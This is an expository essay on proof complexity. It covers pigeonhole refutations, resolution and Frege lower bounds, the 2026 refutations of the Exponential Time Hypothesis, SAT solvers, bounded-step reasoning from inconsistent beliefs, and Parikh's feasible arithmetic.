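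Concepts other than counting can also help. Cook's refutation relies on moving one pigeon and never counts anything. Symmetry helps too, because renaming the pigeons or the holes leaves the list of beliefs unchanged. *Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) observes that the problem becomes trivial if we assume, without loss of generality, that pigeon 1 is in hole 1, pigeon 2 is in hole 2, and so on. A program called BreakID can add such assumptions automatically, along with a proof that they are legitimate. *DRAT and Propagation Redundancy Proofs Without New Variables* (2019) refutes the beliefs by swapping holes, without defining any new variables.

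If a reasoner can define new variables, the pigeonhole beliefs have a short refutation in its system, and no lower bound for resolution changes that. As far as the existence of a short refutation goes, it is therefore correct to object that Haken's theorem and its successors are only about crude rules and have no bearing on what a sensible reasoner can derive. Nobody who can count needs an exponentially long argument.

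Some reasoners, however, have only the crude rules. Grosof and colleagues wrote in 2022 that leading solvers such as CaDiCaL and Kissat essentially search only for resolution refutations of the pigeonhole beliefs, and so take exponential time. Haken's bound limits such solvers regardless of what their designers know about numbers.

A reasoner that can use the extension rule still has to decide what to define, because the rule permits any definition and gives no guidance about which ones will help. *Generalizing Boolean Satisfiability I* reported that virtually nothing was known about choosing new variables to shorten a proof, and gave this as the reason its authors knew of no implementation of extended resolution. Later programs have done better on the pigeonhole beliefs. Grosof and colleagues describe specialised solvers whose refutations grow as n³ in practice, although one solver's refutations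 are shorter than Cook's only when n is at least 128. But researchers regularly use the pigeonhole beliefs to test new solvers, so success on them is weak evidence that a program would find the right definition for an unfamiliar contradiction.

The right concept can be hard to recognise even when it is familiar. The beliefs in Håstad's example together claim that dominoes can cover a 101 × 101 board exactly. Someone who sees the board can refute this at once, because each domino covers two squares and the number of squares is odd. A reasoner that receives the same beliefs as clauses about 20,200 numbered variables would first have to discover that the variables describe a board.

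## How hard is it to find a contradiction in general?

The pigeonhole beliefs are hard to refute by resolution but easy to refute for a reasoner that can count. Other inconsistent beliefs might have no short refutation under any rules, and even when one exists, a reasoner still has to find it.

### Could one proof system make every refutation short?

Stephen Cook and Robert Reckhow, who defined proof systems in 1979, showed that some proof system has a polynomial-size refutation of every inconsistent belief set if and only if NP = coNP. Whether NP = coNP is a famous open problem.

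NP is the class of yes-or-no questions in which every "yes" has a certificate of polynomial length that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is this belief set consistent?" is in NP because a satisfying assignment is such a certificate. coNP is the class in which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this belief set inconsistent?" is in coNP because a satisfying assignment certifies a "no". Cook proved in 1971 that a computer can translate any question in NP, in polynomial time, into a belief set that is consistent exactly when the answer is "yes".

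Suppose some proof system has polynomial-size refutations of every inconsistent belief set. Take any question in coNP and swap its yes and no answers. The reversed question is in NP, so Cook's translation gives a belief set that is consistent exactly when the reversed answer is yes. The original answer is therefore yes exactly when the belief set is inconsistent, and in that case a short refutation certifies the answer. So every question in coNP is in NP. Reversing the questions again shows that every question in NP is also in coNP.

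For the other direction, suppose NP = coNP. Then the problem of deciding whether a belief set is inconsistent is in NP, so every inconsistent belief set has a certificate of polynomial size that a fixed program can check in polynomial time. We define a refutation as the belief set followed by such a certificate. A belief set has a refutation exactly when it is inconsistent, so this is a proof system. Its refutations all have polynomial size, though they may look nothing like arguments.

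Most researchers believe that NP ≠ coNP. A proof would show that P ≠ NP, because P = NP would imply NP = coNP. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* still described P versus NP as open in December 2026. On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic had published proofs of an analogous statement about polynomials, VP ≠ VNP. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) notes that this does not automatically give P ≠ NP.

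If NP ≠ coNP, every proof system has belief sets that are hard for it, but the hard sets may differ between systems. The pigeonhole beliefs are not hard for every system, because we could add a rule to resolution that derives the empty clause in one step from any complete list of them. The rule is sound, and a computer can easily check whether a list has the right form. The same approach works for any family of inconsistent belief sets that a computer can recognise efficiently. So if a family is hard for every proof system, a computer cannot recognise its members efficiently.

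### Where the lower bounds stop

One way to try to prove NP ≠ coNP is to prove lower bounds on proof size for stronger and stronger proof systems. Nobody has proved that any family of belief sets needs refutations of more than polynomial size in ordinary Frege systems or in extended resolution, the system that allows definitions.

Researchers have tried for decades, without success, to prove a superpolynomial lower bound on proof length for a system just above bounded-depth Frege. Its formulas may also use gates that test whether the number of true inputs leaves a given remainder when divided by a fixed prime p, such as whether the number is odd or even when p is 2. Razborov and Roman Smolensky proved exponential lower bounds for circuits with such gates in 1987, but as of 10 August 2026, *Prove any superpolynomial lower bound for AC0[p]-Frege* (2026) listed no superpolynomial bound for the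 proof system, for any prime.

Gates that compute whether a sum is odd or even are difficult to handle because seating pigeons at random does not simplify them. Their output stays undecided until every input is known, whereas a random seating settles most "and" gates, since an "and" becomes false as soon as one of its inputs is false.

Conneryd (2026) recounts in *Random (log n)-CNF Formulas Are Hard for Depth-2 Frege with Modular Gates* that progress came within weeks of that listing. Braun first proved the exponential bound mentioned in the previous section, for resolution over parities. Pang then adapted Braun's method to bounded-depth Frege with these gates in *A Degree–Size Relation for Resolution over Polynomials* (2026).

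Pang replaces each line of a supposed short refutation with a low-degree polynomial that agrees with it on most assignments. An inference can then fail on the assignments where the polynomials are wrong. Pang finds another polynomial, f, such that polynomial calculus can derive the product of f and each of these errors from the beliefs in low degree. Multiplying the whole refutation by f gives a low-degree derivation of f itself. If f has no such derivation, the short refutation cannot exist.

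The method works only for belief sets that need polynomial calculus refutations of very high degree, close to half the number of variables. Razborov's degree bound for the pigeonhole beliefs is about n/2, which is far too low because they have n(n + 1) variables. Conneryd showed that certain random belief sets need a high enough degree for the method to work on formulas of depth 2. Almost all such sets with N variables and about N² clauses of log N literals each need refutations of size at least N^(c√(log N)), for some constant c > 0. This grows faster than any polynomial in N but much more slowly than an exponential.

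Depth 3 requires a degree even closer to half the number of variables. Conneryd also found refutations of the same random sets with a degree lower than depth 3 requires, so other belief sets will be needed. The table shows the best lower bounds for each system, regardless of which belief sets they apply to.

| What each line may be | Best lower bound on refutation size |
|---|---|
| A clause | exponential |
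| A linear inequality (cutting planes) | exponential in a power of n |
| A formula of fixed depth | exponential in a power of n |
| An "or" of statements that a sum is odd or even | exponential (Braun, 2026) |
| A depth-2 formula with remainder gates | more than polynomial (Conneryd, 2026) |
| A formula of fixed depth 3 or more with remainder gates | nothing above polynomial |
| Any formula | nothing above polynomial |

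Some proof systems may be able to prove a given lower bound, while others may not. If a strong system has no short proof that refutations in a weaker system must be long, then no technique that the strong system can formalise will establish that bound. In 2026, researchers obtained one of the first positive results about a system proving lower bounds on the length of its own refutations. They showed that, for certain belief sets, depth-d Frege can refute the claim that there is a depth-d Frege refutation with 2^(n^ε) lines, each of polynomial size.

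### The Exponential Time Hypothesis was false

If NP ≠ coNP, some inconsistent belief sets have no polynomial-size refutations, but their shortest refutations could still be much smaller than exponential. For many years, researchers expected the hardest cases to need exponential-size refutations, even for belief sets whose clauses have at most three literals (3-clause sets). In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which states that for some ε greater than 0, no algorithm can decide within time 2^(εn) whether any given 3-clause set with n variables is consistent.

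OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October 2026. OpenAI's paper is called *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. According to Enter.co, OpenAI's model found the proof on 16 October and checked it the next day in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Root.cz reports that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker time bound than the paper, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis. A month later Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof. Cook (2026) quotes it as "elementary and self-contained" in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

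Both companies' algorithms count the satisfying assignments as well as deciding consistency. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the running time as 2 to the power of a constant times n log log n/√(log n), for clauses of any fixed maximum length. The exponent is n divided by a quantity that grows without limit, so it eventually falls below εn for every fixed ε > 0.

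*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's two methods with a small example. The beliefs "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃" together have five satisfying assignments. Because both beliefs use x₂, we can't count the satisfying assignments of each separately and multiply. The method removes this dependence by changing how the second belief uses x₂.

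1. In the second belief only, replace x₂ with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃, where T is a number we can vary.
2. Write each belief as a polynomial that equals 1 when the belief is true and 0 when it is false. Multiply the two polynomials and add up the results over all eight assignments. The total is 5 − 2T.
3. At T = 0 nothing has changed, and the total is the count we want.
4. At T = 1 the second belief becomes "x₃ or x₃", which shares no variable with the first. The total is 3 × 1 = 3, and two small counts are enough to find it.
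5. The total is a straight line in T, so its value and slope at T = 1 determine its value at T = 0, which is 5.

For larger belief sets, the curve is a polynomial of higher degree, and the algorithm evaluates it at several values of T where the beliefs fall into nearly separate groups. The groups share a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true, and the algorithm tries every possible value of these summaries. The hard part is keeping the groups, the number of summaries and the number of derivatives all small at once.

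### Turning an algorithm into refutations

Any correct algorithm for deciding consistency gives us a proof system. We run the algorithm on a belief set and record every step. If the computation ends with a count of zero, the record is a refutation. A computer can check the record by confirming that each step follows from the one before. Because the algorithm is correct, a belief set has a refutation exactly when it is inconsistent.

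The length of the record is at most polynomial in the running time, so every inconsistent 3-clause set has a subexponential refutation in this system. Someone who did not know the algorithm was correct could still check every step, but would not know that the result showed the clauses were inconsistent. For the same reason, the theorem does not by itself give subexponential refutations in Frege or extended resolution. That would also require sufficiently short proofs in those systems that the algorithm counts correctly.

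The savings appear only at enormous sizes. Even if the unknown constant in the exponent were 1, the algorithm would divide the exponent by only about 2.8 for 10¹⁰⁰ variables. Dias and Lima calculate that the general bound, with a constant of 3, beats trying every assignment only above about 10¹²⁶ variables. They also extracted the actual constants from the proof of OpenAI's sharper bound. If the number of clauses is at most a fixed multiple of the number of variables, the proof guarantees no saving until the total number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits.

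Anthropic's algorithm does better but is still far from usable. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) changes the method so that, when there are as many clauses as variables, it overtakes the best earlier algorithms at about 2⁴²⁰ clauses instead of 2³³⁸⁵⁸. For 3-clause sets in general, the estimated crossover is still about 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

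The new bound also doesn't help with the pigeonhole beliefs. It requires clauses of fixed length, so we have to split each pigeon clause into 3-literal clauses, which adds n − 3 new variables per pigeon clause. That makes (n + 1)(2n − 3) variables, or 19,897 for a hundred holes. With a constant of 1, the bound is then about 2¹⁴⁵⁰⁰, while the hole-by-hole plan in resolution takes about 2¹¹¹ steps. The gap widens as n grows, because the exponent in the new bound grows almost as fast as n².

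Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt stated in 1990. It says that no algorithm decides consistency in time 2^(L^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε greater than 0, where L is the length of the belief set. The new algorithms are compatible with it. Even if the hypothesis is true, refutations need not be long, because a refutation could be much shorter than the record of any search for it.

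### Random belief sets

We can generate a random 3-clause set by repeatedly choosing three variables and negating each with probability 1/2. Each clause rules out one of the eight ways of setting its three variables, so a given assignment satisfies it with probability 7/8. With 100 variables and 600 clauses, the expected number of satisfying assignments is 2¹⁰⁰ × (7/8)⁶⁰⁰, or about 1/49,000. Such a set is therefore almost certainly inconsistent, though no particular clause makes it so. In experiments, nearly all large random sets are inconsistent above a threshold of about 4.26 clauses per variable.

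Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that resolution needs exponentially many lines to refute almost all such sets, if the number of beliefs is a large enough fixed multiple of n. The argument is like the simplified proof of Haken's theorem, with beliefs in place of pigeons. In a random set, any group of beliefs up to some fixed fraction of n has at least as many variables as beliefs. We can assign each belief a variable of its own and set that variable to make the belief true. So every group up to this size is consistent, and a refutation has to use more beliefs than that.

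Let the weight of a line be the smallest number of beliefs from which it follows. Each original belief has weight 1, and the empty clause has a weight proportional to n. So, as in the proof of Haken's theorem, some line C has an intermediate weight, also proportional to n. Let G be a smallest group of beliefs from which C follows.

Suppose a variable x appears in only one belief in G. Since G is as small as possible, some assignment makes all the other beliefs in G true and C false. This assignment must make the belief containing x false, because otherwise C would be true. Changing the value of x makes that belief true without affecting the others, so C must also become true, which is possible only if C contains x. In a random set, a group of this size has many variables that appear in only one of its beliefs, so C must be wide.

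Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's relation between width and length implies that when there are only n variables, needing width proportional to n means needing length exponential in n. For large enough n, the counting algorithm's record is therefore much shorter than any resolution refutation of almost all these sets. Counting gives short refutations of the pigeonhole beliefs, but no familiar idea is known to do the same for random 3-clause sets with a fixed ratio of clauses to variables. These sets are a natural place to look for contradictions that stay hard in every proof system, although the new algorithm shows that "hard" here must mean less than fully exponential.

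### Finding a short refutation

Even if a belief set has a short resolution refutation, that refutation may still be hard to find. A proof system is automatable if some algorithm always finds a refutation in time polynomial in the length of the shortest one. Albert Atserias and Moritz Müller proved in 2019 that resolution is not automatable unless P = NP. Their proof turns the problem of deciding whether beliefs are consistent into a search for a short refutation.

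For any belief set F with n variables, Arteche and colleagues describe a second belief set, Ref(F), which encodes the claim that F has a resolution refutation of s lines. The variables of Ref(F) specify which literals each supposed line contains and which earlier lines it is derived from.

If F is consistent, Ref(F) is false, and we can refute it quickly. Some assignment satisfies F, and it makes a literal true in every supposed line that comes straight from F. Because resolution is sound, it also makes a literal true in each line derived from two such lines. The last line must therefore contain a true literal, but it is supposed to be empty. Pavel Pudlák had shown that resolution can carry out this argument in polynomially many steps.

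Atserias and Müller proved that if F is inconsistent, any refutation of Ref(F) has length exponential in s/n, which is exponential in n when s = n². If F has a refutation of s lines, Ref(F) is consistent and so has no refutation.

An algorithm that automated resolution would therefore let us test whether any F is consistent. We would run it on Ref(F) for a suitable polynomial amount of time. If it found a refutation, F would be consistent; otherwise, F would be inconsistent. This would decide consistency in polynomial time, so P would equal NP. It is hard even to distinguish belief sets that have polynomial-length refutations from those that have no subexponential-length refutations.

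A short refutation narrows the search somewhat. We can derive every clause we can with at most w literals, then increase w until the empty clause appears. If the original clauses are short and the shortest refutation has S lines, Ben-Sasson and Wigderson's relation guarantees success once w is about √(N log S), where N is the number of variables. With 10,000 variables and a million lines, w is about 450, if we ignore the constant. There are more than 2³⁰⁰⁰ clauses of at most that width, which is far fewer than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible assignments but still too many to search in practice.

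Other researchers have extended the theorem to cutting planes, Nullstellensatz, polynomial calculus, and versions of resolution whose lines are "ors" of short "ands". So a reasoner that can add inequalities, as in cutting planes, has short refutations of more belief sets but no efficient general method for finding them unless P = NP. Earlier results show that Frege systems can't be automated under certain cryptographic assumptions, such as that factoring large numbers is hard. For bounded-depth Frege, Arteche and colleagues report only partial results, and nobody has shown that automation on ordinary belief sets is NP-hard.

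Atserias and Müller's argument is hard to extend to the stronger systems because those systems can prove genuine lower bounds for resolution. In resolution, a short refutation of Ref(F) means that F is consistent. But a system that can prove Haken's theorem may have a short refutation of Ref(F) even when F is inconsistent.

Take any F that some assignment makes false, and form a belief set G that means "F or the pigeonhole beliefs". Each clause of G joins a clause of F to a pigeonhole clause. G is consistent exactly when F is. If G had a short resolution refutation, setting F's variables to make one of F's clauses false would turn it into a short refutation of the pigeonhole beliefs, which Haken's theorem rules out. So the strong system can prove that G has no short resolution refutation without settling whether F is consistent.

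Arteche and colleagues proved that, even given such a proof in a Frege system of depth 2 or more, deciding whether the beliefs are consistent is NP-hard if the translation between problems can take quasipolynomial time. Showing that these systems are hard to automate will therefore need new ideas or statements about refutations in systems stronger than resolution. They also proved that, from a certain depth upwards, an algorithm that finds refutations of statements like Ref(F) in quasipolynomial time would yield one that does so for every belief set.

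### What satisfiability solvers do

These theorems are about the worst case, but programs called satisfiability solvers often decide practical problems with very large numbers of clauses. Most leading solvers use clause learning. The nine beliefs about three pigeons and two holes are enough to show how clause learning works.

1. The solver guesses that pigeon 1 is in A. Pigeons 2 and 3 then cannot be in A, so both must be in B, which contradicts "not 2B or not 3B".
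2. It works backwards from this belief, resolving it in turn with the beliefs that forced 3B, 2B, not 3A and not 2A. The result is "not 1A", which it adds to the list as a learned clause.
3. Pigeon 1 must now be in B, which forces pigeons 2 and 3 into A and contradicts "not 2A or not 3A". There are no guesses left to undo. Working backwards again gives "not 1B", then "1A", and finally the empty clause.

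The first conflict takes four resolution steps and the second takes six. Together with the nine beliefs, that makes 19 lines, the shortest refutation possible. Unless a solver also uses some technique that goes beyond resolution, its successful run on an inconsistent belief set always contains a resolution refutation in this way, so Haken's bound applies to its running time. Conversely, Knot Pipatsrisawat and Adnan Darwiche proved that a clause-learning solver that restarts often enough and always makes the right guesses can match any resolution refutation with only polynomial overhead.

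Real solvers do not always make the right guesses. The hole-by-hole plan takes about 2.2 million resolution steps for 15 holes and 121 million for 20, which a fast program could carry out in seconds or minutes. Yet solvers that rely on clause learning alone typically get stuck well before 20 holes. Haken's theorem gives only a tiny lower bound on proof length at these sizes, and the immediate obstacle is finding a refutation of manageable length. The lack of any short refutation becomes the main obstacle only with more holes.

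Symmetry breaking avoids the search, but only if the solver detects that the pigeons are interchangeable. Suppose we add beliefs that bar each pigeon from a few holes, with a different set for each pigeon. There are still too many pigeons, but they are no longer interchangeable, so a solver that looks for exact symmetries may find none. Counting still works, because the extra beliefs do not change the number of pigeons or holes.

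Some solvers work with inequalities, so they can in principle use the cutting planes refutation. Whether they do depends on how the beliefs are written. If a single inequality for each hole limits it to one pigeon, adding these inequalities to the pigeon clauses soon gives the contradiction. If the limit is instead written as a separate clause for each pair of pigeons, the solver first has to combine those clauses into such inequalities.

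A solver of this kind normally adds two inequalities only when a variable in one cancels its negation in the other, as in resolution. If it starts from clauses, it never derives anything stronger than a clause this way. Each clause requires at least one of its literals to be true, so the sum of two clauses requires at least two. Exactly one of the variable and its negation is true, so after they cancel, the sum requires only one of the remaining literals to be true. To derive "at most one of pigeons 1, 2 and 3 is in A", the solver would have to add three hole clauses in which nothing cancels. Some solvers therefore check, before the search begins, for groups of clauses that together mean "at most one".

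The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that a resolution-based solver misses the "global" reason the pigeonhole beliefs are inconsistent, which is that there are more pigeons than holes. He also cautions against concluding that people are better than computers at finding contradictions in general. People recognise the pigeonhole beliefs as a problem about numbers, but most would struggle to do so if the clauses came in random order with the variables renamed. On a random set of 1,200 clauses about 200 variables, a solver can usually find a contradiction quickly, while a person has no pattern to recognise.

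## What can a reasoner with a step budget conclude from inconsistent beliefs?

A reasoner that never finds the contradiction in its beliefs still draws other conclusions from them. In classical logic, every sentence follows from inconsistent beliefs, so it matters which sentences the reasoner can derive within its step budget.

In the usual model of belief, which Jaakko Hintikka proposed in 1962, reasoners believe whatever is true in every possible world they have not ruled out. This makes them logically omniscient, so the model can't describe a reasoner with a step budget. Klassen (2015), in *Resource-bounded inference with three-valued neighborhood semantics*, follows later researchers who grade beliefs by the effort needed to reach them. A sentence belongs to level k if the reasoner can conclude it with effort at most k.

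We can measure effort by the number of lines in a derivation. Each line counts as one step, including a line that only writes down a belief. A reasoner's step budget is the most steps it can carry out.

### The step-budget lemma

Let L be the number of lines in the shortest refutation of the beliefs in the reasoner's proof system, and let c be the number of lines it takes to derive a contradiction from a sentence and its negation. Then a sentence and its negation cannot both have derivations of fewer than (L − c)/2 lines.

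To prove this, suppose that s lines derive A and t lines derive "not A". Joining the two derivations and adding the c lines that combine their conclusions gives a refutation with s + t + c lines. Every refutation has at least L lines, so s + t is at least L − c, and at least one of s and t is at least (L − c)/2.

As a corollary, if a reasoner can derive "not A" in b lines, then deriving A takes at least L − b − c lines. An absurd sentence therefore requires a long derivation if the reasoner can quickly derive its negation and L is large.

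In resolution, c is 1 when A is a single literal. The 19-line refutation for three pigeons and two holes derives "pigeon 3 is not in hole B" in 9 lines and "pigeon 3 is in hole B" in 11. These derivations share two beliefs, so together they have 18 distinct lines, and one more step gives the empty clause. No refutation of these beliefs is shorter, so the lemma implies that a literal and its negation cannot both have derivations shorter than 9 lines.

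For larger pigeonhole problems, we don't know L, but we can use the lower bounds from earlier sections.

| Holes | Proved minimum for L | Lines per sentence with no conflict | Time to write them at a billion lines a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,010,201 | 505,100 | half a millisecond |
| 1,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴ | 31 hours |
| 10,000 | 2.3 × 10¹⁴³ | 1.1 × 10¹⁴³ | about 10¹²⁶ years |

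For 100 holes, the minimum comes from counting the beliefs, and the true limit may be far higher.

The lemma allows one sentence of a conflicting pair to be easy to derive. For the pigeonhole beliefs this is impossible, because all the pigeons are alike and so are all the holes. Suppose d lines derive "pigeon 1 is in hole 1". Swapping the names of pigeons 1 and 2 produces a d-line derivation of "pigeon 2 is in hole 1". The belief that pigeons 1 and 2 are not both in hole 1 then gives a contradiction in two steps, so d is at least (L − 3)/2.

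Similarly, suppose it takes d lines to derive "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1". Renaming the holes gives derivations that exclude pigeon 1 from every other hole, and resolving all n conclusions with the pigeon clause takes n steps. So d is at least (L − n − 1)/n. With 10,000 holes, this is still more than 10¹³⁹ lines. A reasoner limited to resolution will therefore never place any pigeon in a hole, or even rule out one hole for it. All its conclusions will be "or" statements about several possible placements.

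The reasoner also can't use the contradiction to derive unsupported conclusions about other subjects in fewer than L lines. Suppose it has consistent beliefs about geography that share no variables with the pigeonhole beliefs. Any geographical clause it derives in fewer than L lines must follow from the geographical beliefs alone. Otherwise, some assignment to the geographical variables would make all the geographical beliefs true and the clause false. Substituting those values into the derivation would leave a refutation of the pigeonhole beliefs with fewer than L lines, which is impossible.

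### Where the protection ends

A reasoner can reach false conclusions without ever reaching a contradiction. However the pigeons are arranged, at least one of the pigeonhole beliefs is false, and a false belief can produce false conclusions immediately. Suppose pigeons 1 and 2 are both in hole 10,000. From "pigeon 1 is in some hole" and "pigeons 1 and 2 are not both in hole 10,000", the reasoner can derive in one step "pigeon 1 is in one of the first 9,999 holes, or pigeon 2 is not in hole 10,000". Both halves of this conclusion are false. The reasoner did not use explosion, and the conclusion conflicts with nothing else it can derive in a feasible number of steps.

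The lemma is also useless when L is small. If a reasoner believes both A and "not A", one step refutes its beliefs. L is then 3, counting the two beliefs as lines, and the lemma rules out only conflicts between sentences that each have a proof shorter than one line, which no sentence has. The same holds even if the reasoner has a million other beliefs that are all consistent. The reasoner may happen not to put A and "not A" together, but then it avoids the contradiction because of which beliefs it combines, not because the refutation is long.

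Adding beliefs can greatly reduce L. Suppose we add to the beliefs about 10,000 holes that pigeon 1 is not in hole 1, not in hole 2, and so on for every hole. The pigeon clause for pigeon 1 conflicts with these 10,000 new beliefs, and the refutation has 20,001 lines instead of more than 10¹⁴³. A guarantee based on the original beliefs may therefore fail when new ones are added.

A reasoner that keeps its conclusions and builds on them is in effect writing one long derivation. To stay safe, it must keep the total number of lines it has ever written below L − c. At a million lines a second, it would take about seven years to reach the proved minimum for 1,000 holes. A thousand such reasoners sharing all their results would reach it in less than three days.

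Starting again from the original beliefs for each question avoids this, but only for pairs of answers. If m answers together lead to a contradiction in c further steps, the lemma's argument implies that at least one of them took (L − c)/m lines or more. The guarantee is therefore much weaker for someone who combines thousands of answers.

L also depends on the reasoner's rules of inference. With 10,000 holes, a reasoner that can add inequalities and round needs about 5 × 10¹¹ halving steps to derive "at most one pigeon" for every hole, which takes about eight minutes at a billion steps a second. For a reasoner using ordinary textbook logic, no one has proved a lower bound above polynomial, so the lemma gives no comparable guarantee.

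In Kurt Konolige's model of belief, each agent believes whatever follows by its own, possibly incomplete, set of rules. According to Klassen, Hector Levesque objected that the choice of rules was ad hoc. The same objection applies to the step-budget lemma if we don't know which rules a reasoner uses.

A reasoner might try to prove from its own beliefs that its budget is too small to derive a contradiction. Pudlák (2017), in *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, discusses the statement that a theory has no n-symbol derivation of a contradiction. A consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove this statement using a number of symbols polynomial in n. Harvey Friedman proved that the number must be at least some fixed power of n, and later work raised the minimum to order n/(log n)² for certain systems. Ignoring constants, that is about a million symbols when n is a billion.

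These results do not help a reasoner that already doubts its beliefs, because an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, including the false statement that it has no contradiction of a given length. The reasoner could look for a proof in a weaker theory that it trusts more, but Pudlák considers it very plausible that such proofs can't have polynomial length when the trusted theory is sufficiently weaker. Proving this would be extremely difficult, because the claim implies P ≠ NP.

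### Feasible numbers

Rohit Parikh found a set of inconsistent beliefs such that any statement of ordinary arithmetic with a short derivation from them is true. His paper *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) opens with the number 67^(257^729), an example from the logician Paul Bernays. In ordinary mathematics, this number has a decimal numeral, although nobody could write it out in practice.

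Parikh's theory adds the word "feasible" to Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. As Carbone (1999), in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility*, presents the theory, the main new axioms are these:

- 0 is feasible.
- If x is feasible, so is x + 1.
- If x and y are feasible, so are x + y and x × y.
- Any number smaller than a feasible number is feasible.
- θ is not feasible, where θ is a fixed expression for some vast number.

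In the version that Sazonov (1995) describes, θ is an exponential tower with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ stages.

The theory is inconsistent because we can start at 0 and apply the second axiom θ times to show that θ is feasible. The axioms are a version of the ancient sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, yet removing all the grains does not.

In *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, Buss stresses that "feasible" may not appear in the induction axioms. Induction lets us conclude that every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. If induction applied to feasibility, the first two axioms would imply that every number, including θ, is feasible, and deriving the contradiction would take only a few lines.

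Carbone states the main theorem as follows. Suppose a statement B does not contain the word "feasible" and has a proof in the full theory. A primitive recursive function f, which a computer can calculate using loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start, gives a number based on features of the proof. If θ is greater than that number, Peano arithmetic alone proves B.

The theorems of Peano arithmetic are true, so B is true. In particular, any proof of 0 = 1 must be too long or too complicated for the theorem to cover.

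The argument is easiest to see when the proof of B applies the axioms only to particular numbers. Suppose this proof uses the second axiom n times and never uses the axiom about sums and products. Choose a cut-off K between 1 and θ, and read "x is feasible" as "x is less than K". Then 0 is feasible, θ is not, and every number below a feasible number is feasible. The step from x to x + 1 fails only when x is K − 1.

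Each use of the second axiom is therefore false for at most one cut-off. There are θ cut-offs, so if θ is greater than n, then by the pigeonhole principle at least one cut-off makes every axiom in the proof a true statement that Peano arithmetic can prove. B does not contain "feasible", so its meaning has not changed, and Peano arithmetic can prove it too. If θ is a million, a proof of this kind can use the second axiom 999,999 times and its conclusion will still be provable in Peano arithmetic, whereas the obvious refutation uses the axiom a million times.

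Sums and products need cut-offs that are further apart, such as 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each the square of the one before. If two numbers are below one cut-off, their sum and product are below the next, so each use of an axiom can still fail for only one cut-off. With n uses in total, it is enough for θ to be at least 2^(2^n).

Proofs can also use general lemmas that each cover infinitely many numbers, such as "for every feasible x, x² is feasible". Applying this lemma twice gives "for every feasible x, x⁴ is feasible". Applying the new lemma twice gives x¹⁶, and each further round squares the exponent again. Carbone shows that n rounds prove that 2^(2^(2^n)) is feasible in at most 10n + 7 lines. Ten rounds therefore take at most 107 lines and reach a number with more than 10³⁰⁷ digits. Reaching the same number from 2 by squaring one particular number at a time would take 1,024 squarings.

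Lemmas about lemmas are even more powerful. In a construction that Carbone credits to Robert Solovay, a proof with n levels of nesting shows that a tower of n + 1 twos is feasible, and its number of lines is proportional to n. Four levels are enough to prove that 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ is feasible. Because a very large number can have quite a short proof of feasibility, θ has to be large enough to allow for this.

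The full proof has to replace general lemmas with statements about particular numbers. Parikh used a method of David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann that replaces "there is an x" with specific values of x. Dragalin later used cut elimination, which derives each needed case of a lemma separately. Both methods can make a proof enormously longer, so they give enormous values for f.

For the version without sums and products, Carbone reports that θ must exceed n times a tower of k(k + 1)/2 twos with r on top, where n is the number of uses of certain axioms about feasibility, k is the number of steps that infer "there is an x" from a particular case involving feasibility, and r is the number of quantifiers ("for every" or "there is") in the formulas those steps generalise. If r is 1, the tower equals 2 for k = 1, 16 for k = 2, and 2^(2^65536) for k = 3. The condition on θ therefore depends on how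 a proof uses general claims as well as on its length.

The inconsistent axioms can even be useful. Suppose a short proof shows that some number m is feasible. If θ were no larger than m, it would be feasible too, contradicting the last axiom, so m must be less than θ. Carbone points out that short proofs can establish true inequalities like this without considering how θ is built up. If θ were smaller than m, the same argument would prove a falsehood, but the proof would then be too long relative to θ for the theorem to apply.

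Sazonov calls Parikh's formalisation of feasibility very interesting but not completely adequate. Oddly, ten squarings are enough to prove from its axioms that 2¹⁰²⁴ is feasible, although nobody could count that far.

In *Strict Finitism, Feasibility, and the Sorites*, Dean (2018) interprets vague words in general using nonstandard models of arithmetic, which contain infinite numbers above all the ordinary ones. If "feasible" means "ordinary" and θ names an infinite number, all the axioms are true together. Parikh's theorem shows roughly how long a proof must be before it matters that θ is actually a very large finite number.

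A step budget raises the sorites paradox, since a reasoner that can carry out k steps can surely carry out k + 1. In *Feasible constructivism*, Gorbow and Linnebo (2026) argue that any fixed limit on what is possible in practice faces this paradox and depends on accidental facts about us and our surroundings. They propose counting a computation as feasible if its running time is polynomial in the size of the input.

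That works well for a family of belief sets, one for each n, but it gives no limit for a single belief set, because any single number of steps is below some polynomial. The lemma rarely needs a precise limit, though. With 10,000 holes, deriving the conflict takes more than 10¹⁴² lines. A machine that wrote a billion lines a second for a trillion years would produce only about 3 × 10²⁸.

### Thinking about a few pigeons at a time

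Some reasoners have plenty of time but can consider only a little at once. Atserias and Dalmau describe this limit with a game in *A Combinatorial Characterization of Resolution Width* (2002). Urquhart calls the players the Prover and the Adversary in *Width and Size of Regular Resolution Proofs* (2012).

As in Pudlák's game between the Prosecutor and the Defendant, the Prover asks questions and can erase old answers, but here the record holds at most k + 1 values. If the Prover asks again about an erased variable, the Adversary may give a different answer. The Prover wins if the record makes one of the original beliefs false, and the Adversary wins by preventing this forever.

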